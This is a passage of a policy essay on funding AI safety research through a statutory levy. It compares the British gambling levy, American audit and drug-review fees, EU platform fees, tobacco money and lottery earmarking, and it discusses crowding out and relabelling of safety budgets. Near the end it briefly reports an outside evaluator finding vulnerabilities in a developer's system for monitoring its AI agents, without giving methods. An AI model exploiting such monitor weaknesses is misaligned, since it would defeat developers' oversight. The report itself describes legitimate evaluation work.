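Public and charitable money can also influence findings, although critics of company funding sometimes write as if it were neutral. A government that wants to attract AI companies may avoid funding research that would frighten investors. A foundation whose donors fear loss of human control may prefer applicants who share that fear, and researchers who need its grants may exaggerate the danger. A levy-funded body would also be tempted to exaggerate, since an alarming report makes it easier to persuade legislators to renew the levy.

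Lundh and colleagues compared company-sponsored studies with other studies, so their figures measure the difference between the two groups, not how biased either group is. The medical evidence therefore does not show that other funders are unbiased.

A developer's interest is usually more closely tied to a single result than a foundation's or government's. A developer can lose sales when a test of its model goes badly, while a foundation or government rarely loses money over one finding. The developer can also stop researchers with other funding from repeating the test by refusing them access to the model. A foundation that pays for an exaggerated study can't block others from checking it in this way.

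Several sources of money are safer than one. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Companies may have kept their most promising products for trials they funded alone, so sharing the cost may not have caused the difference. A levy fund could reduce its bias by re-checking alarming findings as often as reassuring ones, and by leaving companies, donors and governments free to fund studies its committee rejects.

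### Would pre-registration or disclosure be enough?

*Pre-registration* means publicly recording a study's plan before it begins, so that outsiders can notice if the results never appear. It is much cheaper than a levy and seems to reduce the sponsorship effect that Oostrom found. She reports that the effect in psychiatric trials has declined since 2005, when registration started to become a requirement. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) found that among drug trials without pre-registration, the number of results jumped at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. This suggests that some researchers adjusted their analysis or reporting until their results reached the threshold.

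A registered plan helps only if someone compares it with the final report. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of fair tests in medicine, describes a study of 274 trial plans that researchers submitted to a Danish ethics committee in the 1990s. The final reports differed systematically from the plans and were less likely to mention harms when the harms were significant. The researchers denied suppressing anything, despite clear evidence that they had.

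AI evaluations should be publicly registered in advance, whoever pays for them. If a developer registered six tests and published results for four, outsiders could ask about the other two. But a developer could first run tests privately and register only the ones it expected to pass. Pre-registration also doesn't affect the choice of question, where a levy helps most, because a study that nobody would fund would never be registered.

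Disclosure of funding is weaker still, because people often don't disclose it. Of the 4,936 trials in a database presented at the Peer Review Congress, 35 percent had no reported funding source. TranspariMED notes that medical journals often fail to enforce their rules on disclosing a sponsor's role.

Even complete disclosure does not tell readers how much to discount a result. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias in a trial could not explain the effect of sponsorship, so a careful reader may know who paid and still be unable to find the flaw. In Gujarat, disclosure would have added nothing because everyone knew that the plants paid their auditors. The regulator thought the audits were too unreliable to use as evidence against polluters, so it gave most audits only a token review.

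## Have statutory funds kept their money and their independence?

Under a levy, developers can't withhold payment, but the government decides how much to collect, who spends it and whether the fund continues. Other industries have paid compulsory charges for long enough to show how governments use that power. The British gambling levy is the closest to the AI proposal, because it charges companies for research into the harm their products cause. It also replaced a voluntary system, so the two systems can be compared.

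### From donations to a levy

The voluntary system dates from 2002, when a government review led to a charity, later known as GambleAware, that would fund research and treatment. GambleAware (2026) says it relied on ad hoc donations from gambling companies. Section 123 of the Gambling Act 2005 allowed ministers to impose a levy, although GambleAware says the Act set out no other way of paying for the work. The Scottish Government's *Reducing gambling harms* names section 123 as the legal basis for the present levy, which ministers imposed after holding the power for twenty years.

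Under the old system, the regulator required each gambling company to contribute every year to at least one organisation working on research, education or treatment. The companies chose the organisation and, for the most part, the amount. The five largest promised £100 million to a charity called Action Against Gambling Harms, then announced that GambleAware would get the money instead. In an open letter published by the BMJ at the time, scientists warned that the industry had too much influence over how the money was spent and asked for a statutory levy.

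GambleAware's income reached £86.5 million in 2023–24, according to SBC News' *OHID reveals first recipients of £25m gambling harm prevention grants* (2026). The next year it fell 66 percent to £29.7 million, because companies gave less in the run-up to the levy and the charity received less from the regulator's settlements with companies that had broken the rules.

### Rates, collection and the split

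The levy began on 6 April 2025 and is charged on *gross gambling yield*, the money customers stake minus the winnings they get back. If customers bet £100 and win £90, the yield is £10, and an online operator paying the top rate of 1.1 percent owes 11p. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5 percent, bingo halls and adult arcades 0.2 percent, and family arcades 0.1 percent. The National Lottery, which has its own legal framework and already contributes to the same causes, is exempt according to the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*.

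The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the money. It invoices companies on 1 September, based on their figures for the previous financial year, and they must pay by 1 October. For the first bill, it took nine months of figures from most companies and scaled them up to a full year. About 83 percent of the money came from online and other remote operators, according to *Gambling*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2025).

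The government divides the receipts among three purposes:

- 20 percent for research, through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, with a small part for the Gambling Commission's own studies;
- 30 percent for prevention, through the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) in England and the Scottish and Welsh governments;
- 50 percent for treatment, through NHS England and the same two governments.

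The law limits spending to gambling addiction and related harm, but research's share is less protected than the total. A programme board recommends how to divide the money, and ministers have told Parliament that they will keep the distribution under review. If treatment waiting lists grew, a minister could move five percentage points from research to treatment without breaking the ring-fence. With a £120 million levy, research would lose £6 million, a quarter of its budget.

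### Where the first year's money went

Murray (2025) told MPs that the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. That was about 0.7 percent of the industry's yield and more than the £90 million to £100 million the government had expected, so collection, at least, seems to have worked.

The spending figures are harder to reconcile. A fifth of £120 million is £24 million, but UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* puts research funding for 2025–26 at £22.1 million, without explaining the difference. OHID's first prevention grants came to £25.4 million, which SBC News calls around 30 percent of the levy, but it is 21 percent of £120 million. Scotland and Wales account for some of the gap. Scotland received £7.9 million for prevention and treatment together, so several million pounds of prevention money remain unexplained. Programme running costs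 and grants not yet awarded are more likely reasons than diversion. OHID made further awards in November 2026, adding seven groups to its list and bringing the total to 40, according to Tupikova (2026), in *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*.

The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which is responsible for gambling policy, must publish an annual report on the levy's finances and progress, which should settle the matter. Writing in *Gambling* in March, Murray (2026) expected the first report that summer, but it is unclear whether the department published it by then. An AI statute should set a deadline for such a report and require it to account for every pound collected.

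A related source of money has already gone to the Treasury. Companies that break the Gambling Commission's rules often pay a settlement, and under the old system some of these payments went to charities. PressGiochi's *il ricavato dei regulatory settlements sarà destinato al Fondo Consolidato* (2026) reports that the Commission has decided to send them to the Consolidated Fund to avoid duplicating what the levy pays for. This is reasonable and does not affect the levy itself, but it means that the levy's £120 million is not all additional money.

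A charge can fall behind costs when a government has to approve each increase, as happened with the Commission's own budget. Companies fund the regulator through licence fees, which ministers last reviewed in 2021. Racing Post's *Industry warns of growing financial pressures* reports that the Commission then ran successive deficits and would have exhausted its reserves this financial year without the 25 percent rise that ministers approved for October. The industry's trade body objected that the rise came on top of higher taxes and the new levy. A percentage levy avoids this problem because it raises more as sales grow.

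### Could the industry still take part in the research?

In June 2025, UKRI invited bids to run a £10 million research centre. It described partnerships with organisations outside universities, including industry, as essential. In a separate call for smaller research partnerships, UKRI described project co-leads from industry as "eligible and encouraged".

Researchers told the BMJ that UKRI's policies "will not protect the research process" from the gambling industry, according to Focus Gaming News' *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy could have conflict*. They thought studies funded by the levy could attract the same accusations of bias as studies GambleAware had funded.

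The choice of topics caused as much trouble. Will Prochaska of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads argued in Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) that the gambling industry has always been comfortable with studies of what is wrong with gamblers, and much less so with studies of its advertising and products. He thought the industry could have written UKRI's themes. Levy supporters most want to prevent this influence over research questions, but campaigners accused a public funder of reproducing it even though no company had paid for it.

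UKRI replied that it had never required anyone to work with gambling companies, and that "industry" in the call meant businesses of every kind. It also changed the call repeatedly. Under the version it settled on, companies that pay the levy cannot receive funding and are restricted from co-funding projects. Researchers are not expected to hold a levy grant and a levy payer's money at the same time. In September 2025 UKRI added a theme on how gambling companies' practices contribute to harm.

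Under the one remaining exception, researchers may deal with a gambling company for a limited time if they cannot otherwise do the work, for example to obtain its data. UKRI must approve the contact in advance, and the company may not fund or co-write the study. The winning centre, led by four universities, now describes itself as "free from industry involvement", which is a stronger claim than the rules require.

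Other observers thought UKRI had given way to the wrong side. The blog Velvet Glove, Iron Fist complained in *The battle for the gambling levy millions* (2025) that UKRI had rewritten the terms under pressure from anti-gambling academics and campaigners who wanted the money themselves. UKRI's published log of changes shows that the terms moved towards the campaigners' position, but not whether UKRI gave in to pressure or corrected a badly drafted call. An AI fund would probably face both accusations over its first call for research. Issuing the call as a draft first, as in the earlier grant example, would reduce the damage because changes to a draft look less like concessions.

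Past funding was harder to deal with. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist who had called for a levy in 2014, said that in fields where profits have funded research on harm, good practice is to wait five years before giving grants to people who took the money. John McAlaney, a psychologist who studies online gambling, replied that almost every gambling researcher in Britain had received something from GambleAware. In its guidance to applicants, UKRI (2025) sided with McAlaney, reasoning that it would be unfair to exclude people for having accepted such money when there had been little other funding for the subject. A five-year ban would be hard to apply in AI safety because of the shortage of experts that Charnock and colleagues describe.

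### Independence from the government

Ministers have defended the system mainly by saying it is independent of the industry. In *Gambling*, the gambling minister, Twycross (2026), told Parliament that expert public bodies make the spending decisions under their own conflict-of-interest policies, while the programme board oversees the programme. She had earlier pointed to the board in response to critics in the BMJ, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling minister says levy board will prevent conflicts of interest*. But according to DCMS's *Gambling Levy Programme Board*, the board is not responsible for detailed spending decisions. If it noticed a conflict of interest in a grant, it would have to persuade UKRI to act.

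The board is also part of the government. Its chair is a DCMS director responsible for sport and gambling, and it approves the final draft of the annual report on its own system. In its call for the research centre, UKRI told applicants that it would share their bids with DCMS so that the department could help assess them, although UKRI would make the final decision. DCMS has good reasons to want useful research, but it also looks after an industry that employs people and pays tax. A study showing that the department's rules had failed would embarrass it.

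There is no public evidence that DCMS has blocked a study, but the research programme is too new to have produced many findings that anyone might object to. Its design is much less independent than the allocation committee that levy supporters propose for AI. Ministers could not dismiss that committee's members at will, and no government department would help choose its grants. The first serious test of the programme's independence will come when levy-funded researchers criticise the government, or when the government holds the review it has promised after five years.

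### Refused charities and a gap in funding

Charities could apply for prevention money from 14 January to 6 February 2026. Recipients included GamCare, which runs the national helpline (£4 million), and the education charity YGAM (£3 million). EPIC Restart Foundation, which supports people recovering from gambling addiction, got nothing in the first round, although GambleAware's final accounts show that it had received £454,000.

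LabourList's opinion article *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* complains that OHID also rejected newer charities that had avoided industry money. According to the article, the grounds were unspecified problems with eligibility or due diligence that a conversation with the applicants could have resolved. It says established charities passed more easily because years of industry funding had left them with healthy reserves. The article is partisan and names no rejected charity, but its explanation is plausible, because a rule that requires applicants to prove financial stability favours those the old funder supported, even if the new funder doesn't intend it to. In AI, such a rule would favour evaluation groups that developers or large foundations already pay.

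The timing of the switch to the levy caused more immediate harm. Gambling companies' duty to contribute under the old system ended on 31 March 2025, but charities in England could not receive prevention grants from the levy until April 2026. GambleAware paid for services in the meantime, including £8.3 million in stabilisation money, then closed on 31 March 2026. In a closing letter to a parliamentary committee, *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware*, Hargrave (2026) warned of late decisions and a fragmented system. She was defending an organisation that had wanted a compulsory levy and control over how it was spent, but the government shared at least her concern about late decisions.

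Four days before the closure, Civil Society's *Short-term fund 'rapidly' set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026) reported that DCMS had created an emergency fund for charities that had relied on the old system and failed to win money from the new one. The fund offered up to three months of their previous funding, so EPIC Restart could have received about £113,500 if it qualified. GamCare could manage without such help because it had built a £16 million reserve for the transition, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026).

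Research will take longer still. The centre was due to start in April 2026, a year after the levy began, and the main grants to its partner projects are not due until September 2027. Gambling will have changed little by then, but an AI model that was new when the law took effect would probably be off the market. A legislature could shorten the wait by lending an AI fund its first year's grants from general taxation and recovering the loan from the first levy payments.

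### A fee that another public body must approve

A compulsory fee can give a regulator secure funding without protecting its independence, as with the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting fraud at Enron and WorldCom, and funded it through a compulsory accounting support fee so that it would not depend on the audit firms it inspects or on yearly appropriations. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the board's budget and appoints its members, and since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling it has been able to remove them without showing cause.

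Those powers mattered in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, although the provision violated the Senate's budget rules. In July the SEC's new chairman had the board's chair resign. The board's budget then fell from about $400 million for 2025 to about $362 million for 2026, a cut of over 9 percent. The people who approved the budget wanted a smaller regulator; the companies that pay the fee had not refused to pay it.

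Kalkar and colleagues would give a public body the same power over an AI fund's fees and budget. Some public control over a compulsory charge is hard to avoid, but the law could limit the damage. The previous year's budget could continue automatically unless the approving body rejected the new one, published its reasons and kept any cut within a fixed percentage.

### Deadlines in return for fees

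American drug companies agreed to the 1992 review fees because the Food and Drug Administration was slow and each month of delay cost them sales. In return, the agency accepted targets for speed. It now aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority ones within six. For most new drugs, that period starts when the agency formally accepts the application. Review times roughly halved in the first decade, which helped patients as well as companies.

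The deadlines also changed how the agency made decisions. In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn for safety reasons. The size of the effect is uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn and the agency disputed some of the data. Still, a reviewer who is close to a deadline has an obvious reason to stop pursuing unanswered questions.

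Companies keep their influence because the fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates the targets and fees with the industry and sends the resulting package to Congress. The agency cannot easily abandon these talks, because if Congress did not renew the law, it would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers. The original law also barred the agency from spending the fees on safety monitoring after a drug went on sale. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and again in 2007.

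AI developers would want deadlines for evaluations too, and with a new model every two months, they would have a fair case. Deadlines are less dangerous if missing one never counts as approval. An evaluator that ran out of time could report its unfinished tests, and the developer would have to decide whether to release the model with that statement attached. Research grants don't need an agreement on deadlines, which is a reason to keep them in a separate account.

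### A charge that failed in court

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms and search engines pay the European Commission's costs of supervising them. The Commission divides these costs partly by each service's number of users, and no company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual net income. Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them.

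The companies won on a procedural point. The court held that the method for counting users was an essential part of the charge, so the Commission should have adopted it in a *delegated act*, a general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block, rather than in the individual decisions. The judges kept the fees in force for up to a year after the judgment became final, so that the Commission could redo the method properly and would not have to return the money at once. An AI levy would need a method for counting tokens or AI revenue, and developers' lawyers would examine it just as closely. The method would be safest in the statute itself or in rules that the statute clearly authorises.

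Meta's other complaint, which is a bigger problem for AI, is that a company that loses money pays nothing however many users it has, because the cap depends on profit. Profitable companies can end up covering its share. A platform with net income of €10 billion would owe at most €5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing under the same formula if they remained unprofitable.

### Tobacco money without a ring-fence

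In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. The agreement did not require the states to spend any of the money on preventing smoking, though many people expected them to spend much of it that way. The GAO found that between 2000 and 2005 the states allocated about 30 percent of the money to health care, 23 percent to budget shortfalls and less than 4 percent to tobacco control. Some states sold bonds backed by future payments, so they spent decades of income in a few years.

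Florida, which had settled separately in 1997, put part of the money into an endowment that the legislature could close by an ordinary vote. The legislature drew heavily on it when the state ran short in the recession after 2008, and closed it in 2021. In 2006, voters had amended the state constitution to require a fixed sum each year for tobacco education and prevention. The legislature could not repeal this requirement by an ordinary vote, and the programme survived the recession.

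Few countries would write funding for AI safety research into their constitutions, but an ordinary statute can state the fund's purpose and forbid both transfers to other budgets and borrowing against future receipts.

### When an agency sets the rate

American telephone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet connections for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), not Congress, sets the rate, recalculating it every quarter from cost estimates by the private non-profit company that administers the fund. The campaign group Consumers' Research sued, arguing that Congress had handed its power to tax to the FCC, which had handed it on to the company. A federal appeals court agreed in 2024.

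The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in FCC v. Consumers' Research held that Congress may let an agency set a charge if the statute gives it enough guidance. The law required the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for the programmes, which the majority read as a ceiling as well as a floor. It also described who should benefit and what kinds of service counted. Congress did not have to specify a maximum rate or sum. The private administrator was acceptable because it only made estimates, which the FCC could reject. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the three dissenters, who thought Congress had given away its taxing power.

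Congress could therefore let an agency set an AI levy, and a non-profit fund administrator could propose the rate if the agency made the decision. But "sufficient" is a less useful standard for research than for telephone service. The FCC can compare how many rural households have a connection with how many should, but there is no similar way to tell when there has been sufficient research on deception in AI models. A careful Congress would define the research, identify the payers and set a maximum rate, even though the ruling does not require a maximum.

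The fund's history also shows why the maximum matters. The FCC charges only revenue from interstate and international calls and similar services, and that revenue has shrunk as people moved to internet services that mostly do not pay. The rate rose from below 6 percent in 2000 to about 36 percent in the summer of 2025. A levy on tokens could have the same shrinking base and rising rate if AI companies stopped billing by the token.

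### What the cases mean for AI

| Case | Who pays | Who sets the rate | Who spends the money | Legal protection | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British gambling levy | Licensed gambling companies | Ministers, by regulation | UKRI, the regulator and health bodies | Statute limits spending to gambling harm | Funding gap for charities, and disputed rules on industry contact |
| US audit regulator | Public companies and brokers | The board, with SEC approval | The board | Statute makes the fee compulsory | The SEC can shrink the budget and replace the members |
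| US drug-review fees | Drug companies | Congress, after the agency negotiates with industry | Food and Drug Administration | Statute, but only for five years at a time | Deadlines may have rushed some approvals |
| EU platform fee | Very large platforms and search engines | European Commission, under a cap | European Commission | EU law ties the fee to supervision costs | The court annulled the first decisions |
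| US tobacco settlement | Cigarette companies | A formula in the settlement | State legislatures | Usually none on the purpose | Most of the money went to other uses |
| Universal Service Fund | Telecom companies | FCC, every quarter | A private administrator under the FCC | Statute, which the Supreme Court upheld | A shrinking base drove up the rate |

Most of these failures came from how officials drafted the charge, approved the budget or chose what to spend the money on. None came from companies refusing to pay, so making payment compulsory solves only part of the problem.

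An AI levy would have so few payers that one lawsuit could cut off much of its income. Besides its large gambling operators, Britain has more than 1,100 with a yearly yield below £10 million, and no single small operator can threaten the gambling levy. On the higher revenue figures, OpenAI would provide just over half of the money raised by a levy on it and Anthropic. If OpenAI withheld payment during a court challenge, the fund would have to stop half its grants. The statute should therefore require companies to pay before disputing the levy, and the fund should keep at least a year's spending in reserve.

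Growth creates the opposite danger, of too much money arriving at once. British gambling yield rose 4 percent to £17.5 billion in the latest figures (Evans, 2026, *UK gambling yield up 4% to £17.5bn*), so a levy on the previous year's yield collects about 96 percent of what a levy on the current year's would. If AI revenue tripled in a year, the same method would collect only a third. The fund's income would then triple the following year, probably with no plan for spending it, and a large unspent balance is what tempted the legislature in Florida. A multi-year cap on the fund's income, with any excess reducing the next year's rate, would make the fund a less attractive target.

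The greatest difference is that AI researchers need access to the payers' models and records. Gambling researchers can interview gamblers, use health records or analyse bank data without asking a betting company, so UKRI can treat contact with the industry as an exception. If an AI fund copied UKRI's rule, its researchers would need the exception for much of their most important work, and developers could still refuse them access.

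## Would a fund add useful research?

A fund can keep its money and its independence and still achieve little, if companies, governments and donors spend less on safety research because the fund exists. Its *net addition* is what it spends minus the cuts it causes:

net addition = fund spending − company cuts − government cuts − donor cuts

Suppose a new fund spends £100 million a year. Developers cut their own safety budgets by £20 million to recover part of the levy, the government cuts its institute's budget by £30 million because the institute now seems less necessary, and donors move £10 million to other causes. Total spending on safety research rises by only £40 million.

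| Source of money | Yearly spending without the fund | Yearly spending with the fund | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | £200 million | £180 million | −£20 million |
| Government | £90 million | £60 million | −£30 million |
| Donors | £60 million | £50 million | −£10 million |
| The fund | £0 | £100 million | +£100 million |
| Total | £350 million | £390 million | +£40 million |

Nobody can observe what other funders would have spent without the fund. If developers spent £150 million last year and £180 million this year, but would have spent £200 million without the levy, then the levy reduced their spending by £20 million even though their budgets grew. AI companies are growing so fast that most crowding out would probably take this form of slower growth in budgets.

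### Higher pay for the same researchers

The extra £40 million may also add fewer researchers than expected. Suppose each researcher costs £350,000 a year in pay and overheads, so the original £350 million pays for 1,000 people and £390 million would pay for 1,114. But the fund, the developers and the government institute all want to hire the same people. If their bidding raises the cost of a researcher by 5 percent, £390 million pays for only 1,061. If it raises the cost by 11.4 percent, the whole £40 million goes on higher costs for the same 1,000 people doing the same work.

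This has happened in other fields. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that American government spending on research and development had raised the pay of scientists and engineers, and calculated that estimates which ignored this could overstate the effect of the spending by 30 to 50 percent. Higher pay gives other machine learning researchers a reason to move into safety, but they need time to learn the subject. A fund that grew over several years would therefore waste less on pay rises than one that tried to spend £100 million in its first year.

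### Evidence from research subsidies and charities

Economists have often studied whether companies cut their own research spending when a government subsidises their research. Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined 52 studies published since 2000, adjusting for differences in method and for the tendency of journals to publish striking results. They rejected the idea that subsidies displace companies' own spending, but found no evidence that subsidies led companies to add much money of their own. Roughly speaking, a company that received £1 million did £1 million more research.

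Other reviews are more favourable. *The Effects of R&D Subsidies and Publicly Performed R&D on Business R&D* (2021) reports that most studies found that companies spent more of their own money when they received subsidies. A minority found partial crowding out, and full crowding out was rare. *Public R&D policies and private R&D investment* similarly reports that older studies often found crowding out but newer ones mostly don't. Dimos and Pugh's cautious answer is probably the safest to rely on, because they corrected for selective publication.

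None of this evidence fits a levy closely, because a subsidy gives a company more money to spend and a levy leaves a developer with less. The 2021 review also found that research in public laboratories, which is closer to what a fund would support, stimulates private research. But companies build on public research when they can sell the result. A developer might instead treat an outside group's safety tests as a reason to run fewer of its own.

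Charities are a better guide to what the fund's recipients would do. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) followed the charities behind 5,071 applications to a British lottery programme between 2002 and 2006. It compared the incomes of charities that won grants with the incomes of those that didn't, before and after the decision. It also looked separately at charities that only just won or lost, because chance probably played a large part in those decisions.

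In a study of British grants, Andreoni and colleagues found that winning a grant did not reduce a charity's other income overall. For charities with incomes between £100,000 and £1 million, there was some evidence that £1 of grant raised total income by more than £1. Earlier studies in the United States and Canada had found that an extra dollar of funding reduced donations by 80 cents to a dollar, mainly because charities did less fundraising. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the British grants displaced less income partly because they usually paid for distinct new projects. The benefits were strongest among smaller charities, and crowding out of other income was greatest among those with incomes above £5 million.

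An AI fund that followed this evidence would favour new projects at small groups over general support for large ones. METR, which has $71 million in donor commitments, could cut back its fundraising more easily than a five-person university group. However, the study measured each charity's income, not their combined income. If a donor moves £50,000 from an unsuccessful applicant to a successful one, the grant appears to have attracted new money even though the total has not changed.

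### Lottery money for schools and universities

Governments have stronger reasons to replace their own spending, and American state lotteries show how they do it. Many states promise lottery profits to education. Suppose a legislature plans to spend $1 billion on schools and then receives $100 million from a lottery. It can give all $100 million to schools, as promised, and cut its ordinary contribution to $900 million. The total is still $1 billion, so the schools gain nothing.

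The actual results were better than that. In *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, Evans and Zhang (2007) compared states over time. Of the 38 states with lotteries, 16 reserved the profits for primary and secondary schools. In those states, 50 to 70 cents of each dollar reached local school districts, compared with about 30 cents when states put the profits into their general budgets. The districts spent at least 80 percent of what they received on schools, so at least 40 to 56 cents of each reserved dollar paid for schooling.

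*Does Earmarking Matter?* estimates the advantage of reserving the money at about 36 cents per dollar, near the top of the 20 to 40 cent range implied by Evans and Zhang's figures. Ring-fencing therefore changed what legislators did even when they could easily have got around it, but a large part of the money still went to other purposes.

Governments might offset less of an AI fund's spending by cutting their own, because they spend so little on AI safety. A state that spends billions on schools can cut that spending by as much as its lottery raises for them. A government that spends £60 million a year on an AI institute can cut at most £60 million, even if the fund spends £100 million. Developers' budgets are probably larger, so they could offset more.

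Total spending can also rise while funding for some of the work falls. Bell, Wehde and Wiens-Strucky (2020), in *Supplement or Supplant?*, used data from all 50 states between 1990 and 2009 to study lottery money for universities. After a state began earmarking lottery money this way, its university funding rose by 5 percent and its merit scholarships by 135 percent, but its grants for poor students fell by about 12 percent. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* suggests that legislators may have been trying to please wealthier voters, though the researchers did not test this. A government with a new AI fund might similarly expand research on spectacular dangers and cut its support for work on biased decisions about benefits, and a check of total spending would miss the cut.

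### The National Lottery's additionality principle

Britain has a rule meant to stop the government from replacing its own spending with lottery money. The minister Richard Caborn told MPs that lottery money "must not substitute for services already provided by Government" but could add to them (Hansard, 2002). A later official answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, limits lottery money to projects, or parts of projects, that the government would be unlikely to fund.

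The weakness of this test is that ministers decide what the government is likely to fund. If they refuse to pay for a project, it becomes eligible for lottery money. Klaushofer's *Not everyone's a winner* describes a dispute over up to £45 million of lottery money for a School Food Trust that would advise on better school meals. Supporters could say the trust was an addition because no such body existed, while critics could reply that improving school meals was the government's job.

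Charities campaigned for stronger protection. Lake (2006), in *NCVO welcomes 'additionality' change to Lottery Bill*, writes that the government agreed to require the bodies that distribute lottery money to report how their funding of voluntary groups differed from government spending. Those reports make substitution easier to notice, but the distributors cannot stop a minister from cutting a budget.

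The 2012 London Olympics tested the principle on a much larger scale. The lottery contributed almost £2.2 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). The Games were a one-off event, so this money did not replace spending on an existing programme, but without it ministers would have had to find the money elsewhere. The government redirected £675 million of lottery money to the Games in 2007, and the lottery's community fund now expects to get back substantially less than that in 2030, according to Civil Society's *Government to return 'substantially' less than £675m borrowed for Olympics, report predicts* (2026). Even so, ministers reaffirmed the principle this year, according to UK Fundraising's *Government launches call for evidence on how National Lottery good cause funding*.

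An AI fund would need a more specific test than whether the government is "unlikely" to pay. The statute could list the existing programmes that ministers must continue, with their budgets, so that anyone could see when the fund started to replace them.

### Rules to prevent substitution

Any such rule needs a *spending baseline*, a record of what each payer spent before the levy. A developer that expects a levy in 2028 could postpone hiring in 2027 to lower its baseline. Averaging several earlier years would make this harder, but the baseline would still become outdated as the developer grew. OpenAI's 2023 promise had this problem. According to Gan, the company pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If its total doubled every year, the pledged amount would be only 1.25 percent of the total after four years.

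The baseline could instead be a percentage of the developer's research budget, so that it grows with the company. The developer could then lower the requirement by recording some of its research as product development.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a tax credit whose maintenance of effort rule uses the previous year's spending as its baseline, which rewards companies for uneven budgets. A developer that alternated between spending $30 million and $50 million a year would qualify every second year, although its average spending never rose. A compulsory rule would instead discourage temporary increases in spending. If a developer spent an extra $10 million on a promising one-year project, it would have to find another $10 million of safety work the following year, so it might not start the project.

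Governments need a maintenance rule too. American school districts that receive federal money for poor pupils under the Title I programme must use it to add to their other funding. They can lose some of this money if their own spending falls below 90 percent of the previous year's. But a district that cut its spending by exactly 10 percent a year would comply every time, and after five years would be spending 59 percent of the original amount. Comparing spending with that of a fixed year, adjusted for inflation, would prevent this decline. A government could still comply on paper by counting other programmes, such as Britain's new cyber shield, as AI safety.

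The law should also forbid developers from deducting the cost of in-house work from the levy. Otherwise, a developer that owed £20 million could deduct the cost of its existing £20 million safety team and pay nothing. The ban would not stop the developer from cutting the team afterwards, so the statute needs both rules. A developer might also move the team into a separate non-profit and have it apply to the fund for grants. The allocation committee should therefore ask who previously employed the applicants and whether that employer still pays for the same work.

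Donors are the hardest group to control, because no legislature can reasonably order a foundation to keep funding a subject. The fund could give them a reason to keep giving by matching, pound for pound, their grants to projects they choose. It would still pay for some work that the donors would have funded anyway.

A fund could use Andreoni and colleagues' method to measure part of its net addition to research. It would follow applicants who narrowly missed a grant and find out whether they did the work with other money. If six of ten such projects went ahead anyway, the fund could assume that most of its similar grants had paid for research that would have happened without it. This would cost little more than a yearly survey and be more informative than asking applicants whether they need the money.

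### Relabelling

All these rules depend on a definition of safety research, and developers can exploit a vague one. Suppose a developer must keep its safety budget at £40 million. It drops £10 million of research on deception and adds a £10 million project to make its coding assistant follow instructions more reliably. The project makes the assistant safer in a sense, so the developer reports an unchanged safety budget. But it would have paid for the project anyway to win customers.

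Measuring computing power would not reveal the switch, so an auditor would have to read the project's plans and ask which team uses the results.

Suppose auditors examine one project in ten and recognise half of the relabelled projects they see. A developer that relabels a project then has a 5 percent chance of getting caught. If relabelling saves it £10 million, the penalty would have to exceed £200 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the saving. Few legislatures would impose a fine that large over the classification of a research project. More frequent audits would help, as would counting only projects whose results the developer publishes, since outside researchers could then object to a doubtful label.

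A narrow list of approved topics would be easier to audit than a broad definition, but it would exclude new ideas until someone updated the list. The definition matters less for the levy than for a required safety budget, because a developer owes the same levy however it labels its projects. The fund can control how it spends its own £100 million, even if developers hide some of the cuts to their own safety budgets.

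### Can outsiders use the money?

Some valuable outside research costs very little. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and, according to Charnock and colleagues, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. At the $400,000 a year assumed earlier for an evaluator, three weeks cost about $23,000. METR needed Anthropic's permission far more than a grant.

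Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. They want auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training process and how the company divides its computing power. A large fund without the access duty described earlier would push researchers towards questions they can study from outside.

Giving evaluators access also takes up the developer's time. Charnock and colleagues point out that embedded assessments can slow or displace a developer's other work, and suggest standard contracts and a dedicated member of staff to help the evaluators. If the developer takes that person from its safety team, the assessment itself crowds out some safety work. The levy could pay that person's salary, as long as the developer could not choose which assessments they helped.

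Researchers can study open models without permission, because anyone can download and alter them. These models suit work on general methods, and the computing costs can be modest. But they may lack dangerous behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems, and £100 million would not be enough to train a comparable model. To study those systems, the fund would have to negotiate time on the developers' computers or persuade the legislature to make developers provide it.

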